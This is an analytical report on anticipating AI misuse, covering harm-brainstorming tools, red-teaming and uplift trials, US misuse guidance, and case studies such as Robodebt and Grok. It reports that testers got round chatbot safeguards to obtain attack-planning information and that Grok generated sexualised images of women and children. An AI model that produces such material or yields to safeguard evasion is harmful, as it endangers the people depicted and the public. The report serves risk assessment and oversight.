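### Asking what harm would follow

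Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, start from five kinds of bias and ask people what harm each could cause. The kinds are unrepresentative data, poor proxies, flawed model design, unsuitable tests and, closest to misuse, use in a setting the model wasn't designed for.

The researchers wrote short scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring, each addressed to someone in one of four roles: the patient or job applicant, a marginalised group of patients or applicants, the developer, or the hospital or company. Combining two fields, five biases and four roles gave 40 cases. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each judged two scenarios, choosing up to two harms from a fixed list.

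These were the most common answers when the training data left out some groups:

| Role | Diagnosis | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or applicant | Worse health or well-being (60%) | Lost opportunity (58%) |
| Developer | Worse health or well-being (67%) | Lost opportunity, alienation, and worse health or well-being (41% each) |
| Hospital or company | Worse health or well-being (50%) | Lost opportunity (68%) |

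Answers differed more by field than by role. For marginalised groups, students chose from a different list of harms and picked stereotyping most often in both fields. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the kind of bias changed the answers in each of the eight combinations of role and field, and found strong evidence that it did in only one, marginalised groups of patients. Each scenario received about 16 answers, so a figure of 60 percent has a margin of error of roughly 24 percentage points.

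The larger problem is that the answers came from students imagining the roles and from GPT-4. Most of the students were studying computer science or similar subjects. GPT-4 answered every question, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. Some choices suggest confusion. Students who chose harm to health as a harm to the hospital may have been thinking of its patients, although the researchers interpret the answer as damage to the hospital's reputation.

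The fixed list also kept people from naming harms the researchers had not thought of, and the researchers had left out harms to society as a whole. Open questions can produce more fundamental objections. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients, for example, objected to scoring everyone in the first place, an answer that was not on ECHO's list. A city could still use such scenarios to start a discussion with claimants if it lets them reject the scenario or add their own.

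### Lists written by language models

The best-known tools that use language models to list possible harms date from 2023 and 2024. They ran on models that are now several generations old, so their results only show how those older models performed. The tools differ mainly in what they prompt the model to combine.

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) paired each common type of AI failure with the people it might affect, and generated examples of harm for each pair. For a benefits model, one pair might be a false alarm and a claimant's child.

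*Farsight* (2024) presents a tool for developers who build applications on language models. The tool uses a developer's instructions to the model to generate a tree of possible uses, the people each use affects, and the harms to them. It also retrieves reports of similar incidents. The designers let developers edit every branch, hoping that taking part would teach them to spot harms on their own.

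*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) generated possible uses of a technology and sorted them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. In a test on facial recognition, 25 AI practitioners rated the uses as realistic and 94.5 percent of the risk classifications as accurate. The practitioners had not been familiar with many of the uses, which suggests the tool can add something new but also makes their ratings of realism less reliable.

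#### A comparison with unaided teams

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether such help improves a team's work. They reviewed eight earlier tools, including these three, and found that all of them served individuals working alone. They then ran ten workshops with 54 people, some of whom had AI assistance.

Some teams used a Futures Wheel, in which people write down what would follow if a system became common, then what would follow from each of those effects. Others chose someone the system affects and described what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. A third group of teams worked from a blank page.

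AI assistance improved the assessments for a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates donated kidneys. The researchers suggest that current models may help less where deep expertise matters. Two examples cannot establish that rule, but if it holds, AI may be less help in assessing a city's benefits model, which has more in common with kidney allocation than with a general chatbot.

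Participants used the assistance less when thinking of ideas than when grouping them and planning safeguards. They also preferred to ask for help rather than have the software interrupt. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer only hints in the early stage, and only when a team is stuck.

### Choosing between the sources

No study has compared incidents, affected people and language models on the same system, so this comparison is partly a judgement.

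| | Past incidents | Affected people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Limited to what has already happened, though it may be new to the team | Can challenge the purpose of the system, if the questions are open | Can suggest uses that practitioners don't know |
| Realism | High, but the circumstances may differ | High for daily consequences, lower for technical details | Often plausible, but untested |
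| Coverage | Skewed towards harms that reach the press | Depends on who takes part | Broad, but possibly weak on specialised systems |
| Cost | Little to search, more to judge relevance | Highest, because the team must recruit and pay people | Little to generate, more to sort |

Sorting the suggestions can easily take longer than expected. If a model generates 200 possible misuses and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, the review takes ten hours.

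The city could first hold its own sessions, with claimants taking part, and then search the incident databases. After that, it could ask a language model about the combinations of actor and feature that still have no entries. Asking the model last reduces the risk that its suggestions narrow what people think of.

### Whether generated lists foresee real harm

No published study appears to have checked a generated list of misuses against the harms that later occurred, but a few have made related comparisons. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with recorded incidents, and found that both groups pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks in language-model software with thousands of incidents.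 More than a third of the incidents fell outside the ranking's scope, many because they involved other kinds of AI.

*Whose Risks Count?* comes closest, because it compares warnings with later incidents. In 45 percent of cases, companies had already disclosed the type of risk. But they wrote those warnings for investors, and many were vague. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up.

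A proper test would begin with a register of systems compiled before anyone knew which would cause harm. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes keeping such a database for other reasons. For each system, one team would list possible harms without the tool and another would do so with it. Both lists should be the same length, since a longer list will match more harms by chance. Researchers would date and lock the lists. Testing on old systems would be much less convincing, because a language model may have been trained on reports of what went wrong.

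The researchers would then need to look for harm through complaints, staff interviews and audits instead of waiting for news reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, half of the incidents with both dates known entered the record more than 117 days after the harm began, and a quarter took more than 485 days. Judges who didn't know which list an entry came from would decide whether it described the actor, the action and the victim closely enough to count.

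The test would have to be large. Suppose one system in ten is misused in a way the researchers can detect, teams without the tool foresee 40 percent of those misuses, and teams with it foresee 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 100 misuses, and therefore about 1,000 systems. This assumes that a misuse on one list is no more likely than the others to be on the second list. If the two lists tended to contain the same misuses, fewer systems would be enough.

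Prevention also complicates the count, because a prediction will look wrong if a team reads it and blocks the misuse. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the lists from the teams that run the systems, but withholding a warning of serious harm would be hard to justify. They could instead share the lists and also count attempts that a safeguard stopped.

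## Judging which misuses are likely and serious

An organisation can usually identify more possible misuses than it can guard against at once. To decide which to tackle first, it has to estimate how likely each misuse is, how many people it would affect and how badly it would hurt them.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, set out three stages for judging how likely a misuse is: plausibility, performance and observed use. They designed the stages for malicious use of general-purpose systems such as chatbots, but a city can also apply them to its benefit scores.

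| Stage | Question | Suitable evidence | Example: staff who look up people they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can anyone use the system this way at all? | Adversarial testing | A tester with an ordinary staff login tries to open a neighbour's file |
| Performance | How well does it work, compared with other means? | Controlled trials, benchmarks and cost estimates | The tester checks whether the file reveals more than a search of social media |
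| Observed use | Does anyone do it? | Monitoring, investigations and incident records | An auditor looks for staff who opened files unrelated to their cases |

Teams can also use the stages to decide what to spend money on first, since an afternoon of testing costs much less than a trial. But a team that already has evidence of a misuse does not need to show first that it is plausible.

#### Adversarial testing

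In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people act as attackers, and a single success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests that the US Government Accountability Office ran on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. All four produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in under 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards reacted every time, but the testers got round them with common techniques. The tests show that such misuse is plausible, but measuring how much the chatbots help an attacker would require comparing them with other sources of information.

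A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a better prompt, extra software or further training might bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, counting a misuse as plausible if the system comes close enough that such improvements could enable it.

Who tests a system also affects which risks are found and reported. A developer's employees know the system best but may feel pressure to play down a risk that would delay a launch. Outside contractors bring other expertise, though a confidentiality agreement may keep them from publishing what they find. An independent body could set the terms of access and make the results public.

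#### Trials with and without the system

To measure performance, researchers can randomly give some people the system and others only the tools that already exist, then compare how many complete a task. The difference is called uplift:

uplift = success rate with the system − success rate without it

Suppose 100 people try a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, using only a search engine, and 10 succeed. Of another 100 who also have a chatbot, 18 succeed, so the uplift is eight percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so this trial is too small to show whether the chatbot helps. The researchers would need about 290 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true eight-point difference.

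Researchers cannot ethically give a new system to a real propaganda agency to see what happens, but they can sometimes find a safer substitute. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, so someone could plausibly have used the model to fake public opinion.

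### Why the comparison must be with existing tools

To estimate marginal risk, or the harm a system adds, a trial must give the comparison group the tools that already exist. If the comparison group in the trial above had been denied a search engine and only 2 of 100 people had succeeded, the measured uplift would have been 16 percentage points, half of it from information anyone can look up.

In an early study of biological weapons in 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The study attracted attention from policymakers, but it did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it could not show how much help they added. Later studies that measured this uplift had less clear results, according to Goldstein and Sastry. Those studies used models that are now several generations old,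 so they cannot establish how much current models add.

The right comparison for a model depends on which misuse its developer fears. A developer worried that the model could carry out cyberattacks alone should compare it with human experts. If the worry is that it finds software flaws faster, the developer should compare it with specialised tools that do the same job. Cost and reliability also matter, because criminals have little reason to switch to an expensive tool that often fails.

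Estimates of marginal risk can mislead if the baseline changes with each release. If a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, five releases could each add four points of uplift without causing alarm, although together they add 20. The developer should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without a language model.

Goldstein and Sastry reason that bad actors are unlikely to choose a system that offers no advantage over other tools. This makes sense for criminals who learn what works, but less sense for officials. An immigration service, for example, might use benefit scores in its own decisions without testing them for that purpose. In such cases of function creep, poor performance may make the misuse more harmful without making it less likely.

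### What monitoring detects

Real cases can correct a team's assumptions about who will misuse a system and how. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide their activities. Goldstein and Sastry therefore recommend recording who misused a system, what they used it for and how often it happened.

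AI companies can monitor the prompts and answers on their own services, and some publish threat reports about the accounts they ban. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The report gave evidence about who was behind the attacks and why, but a single detected campaign cannot show how common such attacks are.

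Detected cases are a skewed sample because some misuse is easier to notice. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for clumsy scams and another 100 use it for careful espionage. If the company catches 60 percent of the scammers and 5 percent of the spies, its report will contain 60 scam cases and 5 spying cases, making scams look 12 times as common. If the company later doubles its detection rate for spies, reported espionage will double even if the real amount stays the same.

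Companies also cannot monitor models that people download and run on their own computers. To study misuse of these models, investigators depend on criminal forums, leaked chat logs and interviews, which also miss cases. Collecting more cases in the same way does not remove the skew if the undetected cases differ from the detected ones.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* treats attempts to misuse AI as a reason to keep strengthening safeguards as the technology advances. A blocked attempt shows that someone wanted to misuse the system, but a company that counts only blocked attempts learns little about the people who got through.

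A city can get a less skewed estimate of misuse by checking a random sample of its staff's searches than by counting complaints. Complaints are likely to understate the problem because people seldom learn that someone has opened their file. Suppose staff make 100,000 searches a year and complaints reveal 20 improper ones. An auditor who checks 5,000 random searches and finds 4 improper ones would estimate 80 a year, with a plausible range of about 22 to 205.

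### US guidance on powerful models

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives developers voluntary guidelines based on marginal risk. It covers large general-purpose models that someone could deliberately use to harm public safety or national security, for example by developing weapons, attacking computer networks or creating sexual images of children. It does not cover smaller, specialised models, such as one that scores benefit claims, though the institute acknowledges that people can misuse those too.

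The guidelines set seven objectives. Developers should identify possible misuses, plan how to manage them, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done.

The institute also explains why a model's abilities alone are a poor measure of risk. Many attacks require a chain of steps, and a model may help with only some of them. If an attack takes five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. A model that raises one step's chance to 90 percent raises the overall chance to about 6 percent, while controls on materials needed for another step could cut the overall chance to almost zero. The institute also warns that cheap tests can suggest dangers that more realistic tests do not confirm.

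#### Present status

The guidance appears never to have become final. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no later step. In January 2025, days after NIST published the draft, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, though the draft is also based on an act of Congress.

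NIST has since issued drafts on narrower subjects. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* covers a draft on automated tests of language models, with comments due in March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another, about measuring uplift, on 24 November and invites comments until 22 February. "SI" apparently stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's website now lists as a topic.

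#### The objection about discrimination

The first draft of AI 800-1, from 2024, explicitly excluded bias and discrimination. In a joint response, CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits that study technology and society, called this a significant oversight. They argued that people can deliberately use models to discriminate, for example by removing a model's safeguards so that it produces material promoting violence against minorities.

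They also pointed out that other misuses affect groups unequally. Fake intimate images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. Safeguards can add to this inequality, since automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ+ people more than others. If a tool for detecting fake intimate images worked poorly on these groups, they would be less protected.

The January 2025 draft's statement of scope still does not mention discrimination, and it refers developers to other guidance for risks it does not cover. The institute could reasonably argue that guidance on public safety needs limits and that accidental bias is not misuse, but neither point justifies leaving out deliberate discrimination. The omission matters when teams rank misuses, because a team that counts only total casualties or losses may overlook a misuse that concentrates harm on one group.

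### Rating two misuses of a benefit score

Suppose the city rates two misuses on its list: improper look-ups by employees and the transfer of everyone's scores to another agency. It estimates the expected reach of each by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would affect.

| | Improper look-ups | Transfer to another agency |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in a given year | Nearly certain, with about 20 cases | 5% |
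| People affected if it happens | 20 | 40,000 |
| Expected reach per year | 20 | 2,000 |

Look-ups are the most likely misuse, but the transfer has the largest expected reach, 100 times that of look-ups. The ranking by reach does not depend on the exact estimate of 5 percent, because look-ups would come first only if the yearly chance of a transfer were below 0.05 percent.

Expected reach can also give a false impression of a typical year. The transfer's expected reach is 2,000 people a year, but it will affect nobody in most years and 40,000 people if it happens. Over ten years, a 5 percent yearly chance adds up to about a 40 percent chance of at least one transfer. The city cannot be sure of getting the data back afterwards.

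Neither ranking accounts for severity. An employee who finds an ex-partner's new address might use it to attack them, while most people whose scores are transferred might never notice any effect. Suppose 1 in 20 look-ups leads to serious harm, an average of one case a year. The transfer would cause as much expected harm if 1 in 2,000 of the people affected suffered something equally serious, such as wrongful detention. At a rate of 1 in 200, the transfer would be ten times as harmful, and at 1 in 20,000, a tenth as harmful.

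The city is unlikely to know these rates, so it should record the worst realistic outcome of each misuse, who would suffer it and whether anyone could undo it, instead of combining everything into a single score. The total of 40,000 people doesn't show that migrants would probably bear most of the serious harm from the transfer.

Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to what already exists. Employees could open claimants' files before the city bought the model, so perhaps 18 of the 20 look-ups would happen without it. The city is still responsible for preventing all 20, and reviewing staff searches would help. The model adds more to the risk of a transfer to another agency, which may want a ranked list of suspects more than a list of names.

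The order in which the city addresses misuses also depends on the cost of preventing them. If the city can cheaply review searches and prohibit transfers, it should do both at once. The ranking matters most when the city doesn't have enough staff or money for two safeguards.

### Asking experts

Where nobody has records or trials, a team can ask experts for estimates. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the group.

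*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, three of which involved malicious use. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

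They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks and another in which they made practical, cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
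| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The order within this group means little, because the averages are almost equal and the intervals overlap. Competition and weapons both averaged 3.49, but the experts gave weapons a higher chance of catastrophe. The intervals show uncertainty about the panel's average, but individual experts disagreed much more widely about the chance of catastrophe.

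The ranking also depended on the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent of experts chose them. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth, compared with twentieth when ranked by severity.

The percentages are opinions and may be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The threshold for catastrophe also covered very different harms, so one expert might have imagined a million deaths and another a financial loss. Another way to test such judgments is to check whether earlier forecasts of AI misuse proved right.

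These categories are too broad to help a city choose between look-ups and transfers, but the procedure can help. Suppose five people who know the system separately estimate the yearly chance of a transfer at 1, 2, 5, 5 and 30 percent. The median, 5 percent, gives an expected reach of 2,000 people, and the mean, 8.6 percent, gives 3,440. Before choosing either number, the city should find out why one person said 30 percent, because that person may know that the other agency has already asked for the scores.

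## Comparing forecasts of abuse with what happened

A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. People warned about the Dutch childcare benefits affair, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, three of the best-documented abuses of recent years. In Australia and at xAI, the warnings came before the worst of the harm began. Experts have also predicted abuses that did not arrive when expected, as with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and fake media in the 2024 elections.

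### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. According to NL Times (2020), from 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form wrongly or paid too little of their share of the costs, and regarded dual nationality as suspicious. It stopped allowances without giving reasons and demanded earlier payments back. A risk model helped choose which applications staff examined, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

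The model selected cases, but the rules meant that a small mistake could ruin a family financially. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not document €500 of their own share of the childcare costs might have to repay all of it. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and whose two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that figure does not show how many removals the affair caused.

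The number of victims is uncertain. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, so this figure doesn't measure how many people the model picked. Compensation payments are also an unreliable guide to the number of victims. A newspaper investigation, reported in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), found that at least 20,000 parents who received compensation were not victims.

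The best-known warnings came after the harm had started. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal expert at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families that August. Yet the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019.

*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, explains why the policy lasted. The committee found that agencies justified anti-fraud work by the money it would recover, which encouraged them to look for fraud "even where none existed". Members of parliament and journalists had demanded toughness, and the administrative courts knew about the devastating results but ignored them. The committee concluded that the patterns behind the affair persist.

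### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the department's system divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

Someone might earn A$26,000 in six months, lose the job and claim benefits for the next six, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging would spread that income across the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits. The method works only for people with steady incomes, which people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have.

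Another department had identified the legal problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". A Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But Human Services told its minister in January 2015 that the law might need to change, and Social Services raised the point with Human Services throughout January and February. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless stated that no new legislation was necessary.

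Later warnings were public. The record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal had ruled against averaging in many cases. The department did not appeal, so those rulings set no precedent.

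*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, but that report comes from a government whose party had opposed the scheme.

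The preface to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes a rushed scheme, little interest in whether it was legal, and public servants eager to please ministers "on a quest for savings". The commissioner also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The savings forecast was also poor. In a passage reproduced by Self Employed Australia, the commission suggests that officials assumed hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant as many debts. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, and those had probably yielded most of the overpayments.

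### Sexualised images made with Grok

Users of the social network X can ask Grok's account there to alter a photograph. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

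Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% (1.8 million) |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% (3 million) |

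Computer Weekly reported the AI Forensics figure and added that 81 percent of the people in those images appeared to be women. None of these definitions required the person to be real or to have refused consent, so the totals are not counts of unlawful images.

The most widely quoted number, 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, is extrapolated from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is appalling. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, goes too far in calling these "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because the figure is an estimate and the centre's definition of a sexualised image is broader than many legal ones.

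#### Who had warned

Non-consensual deepfake pornography was among the easiest misuses of AI to foresee. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were of this kind.

On 14 August 2025, fifteen organisations asked American authorities to investigate Grok's new image and video generator, which had a "spicy" setting that produced nudity. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) noted that this setting did not yet work on photographs that users uploaded, and warned that removing that limit "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". The organisations were right about the danger of letting people alter real photographs, but the many deepfakes that followed were mostly still pictures posted by Grok's public account, not "spicy" videos.

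Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams also repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. Those teams struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI, whose AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. The account relies largely on former employees, some of them anonymous.

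European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

#### What the company and regulators did

X restricted image generation on the Grok account to paying users on 8 January. A week later it said nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused to make pictures of people in bikinis but still made ones of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. IBTimes UK's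 *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation found explicit material on the platform in June.

The company, now part of Musk's SpaceX, said that users had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Blaming users fits the evidence poorly. They typed short requests in public, and one person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that since the previous spring Grok had complied with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone.

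Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It is examining, among other questions, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission began its own investigation later that month, and it was still open in early December. On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX. The states allege that executives chose weak safeguards to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), but no court has ruled on that claim.

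### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. At that point it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

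The more likely reason there was no wave of abuse is that GPT-2 wandered off the subject after a few paragraphs, so a propagandist still needed people to write or heavily edit the text. Withholding the model probably does not explain it, because two graduate students published their own version in August 2019, and no wave of abuse followed the full release either.

OpenAI's forecast looks less mistaken now that models have improved. The company foresaw the abuse but expected it several years too early. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 49 AI-generated news sites in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. In September 2023, a site with links to Russia began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) found that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and that readers considered them about as persuasive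 as its earlier ones.

### Fake media and the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years, partly because billions of people were due to vote. Many commentators expected deepfakes to decide close races.

Researchers who counted cases found far fewer than these warnings implied. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute identified 16 AI fakes that went viral during Britain's general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that any had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from elections around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. AI therefore added little risk,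 since a misleading caption on a genuine video can deceive viewers just as a deepfake can.

These counts probably miss many fakes that circulated in private messages, and they do not measure how many votes each fake changed.

Deepfakes harmed some candidates whether or not they affected votes. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, found sexually explicit deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress in 2024, 25 of them women. A forecaster who considered only whether fakes would change who won would have missed this harm.

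The threat has also changed since 2024. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won easily, but a similar fake could matter in a closer contest. In experiments Hause Lin and colleagues published that December, a conversation with a chatbot moved voters who opposed a candidate toward that candidate by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, which most voters might not do during a campaign. Still, the results suggest that chatbot persuasion deserves as much attention as faked video.

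### Failing to foresee and failing to act

Better brainstorming would not have prevented Robodebt, because the government already had a correct legal opinion. The same is largely true of Grok. In the Netherlands, foresight might have helped at the start, but after 2017 the authority's problem was that it did not act on what its own expert had written.

All three organisations had something to gain from continuing. The Dutch authority recovered money, Australian officials had promised savings, and Grok's daily downloads rose 72 percent in the first weeks of January from the same period in December. The warnings also came from people who could not stop the practice, such as lawyers in another department or safety staff at a sister company. A list of misuses should therefore record who can stop each one and whether that person's budget or targets depend on letting it continue.

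Such lists of actors tend to leave out powerful institutions and ordinary people. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 focused on malicious outsiders and did not mention students, who later handed in essays written by its successors. A government department is unlikely to list itself as a threat to claimants, or to list a court that later upholds its mistakes. The people who abused Grok included everyday users of a social network. Many of their victims had never used Grok, so a company that studied only its customers' safety would have overlooked them.

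### How hindsight distorts the record

People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won but asked them to judge from the other facts alone. Their average was 57 percent.

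An inquiry into a scandal can also make warnings look more reliable than they were, because investigators search the files for the warning that came true. Suppose a ministry's lawyers question 100 proposals in a year and 10 prove unlawful. Anyone investigating one of those 10 will find a clear warning, but when the lawyers wrote it, such a warning had only a one in ten chance of being right.

Hindsight can also make a failed forecast look more foolish than it was. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was more reasonable than it now seems, because in February 2019 nobody knew how people would use a fluent text generator, and delaying the full release by nine months did little harm.

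Even when it is reasonable to doubt a warning, there is less excuse for not checking it. A one-in-ten chance that the Australian government would raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people would have justified asking for an authoritative legal opinion in 2015. The government asked its solicitor-general in 2019 and abandoned averaging within two months. Anyone at xAI could have tested the warning about Grok in minutes by uploading a colleague's photograph, with permission, and asking Grok to show the colleague in a bikini.

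### Why these cases give no success rate

Warnings about abuse came true three times in five in these cases, but that rate can't be generalized to other warnings. People remember these cases because the harm was spectacular or the forecast was famous, and most combinations of warning and outcome leave little record.

| | Serious harm followed | Little harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | Inquiries and lawsuits uncover the warning | Mostly forgotten, unless the forecast was famous |
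| Nobody warned | Observers often assume that someone should have | Nobody records it |

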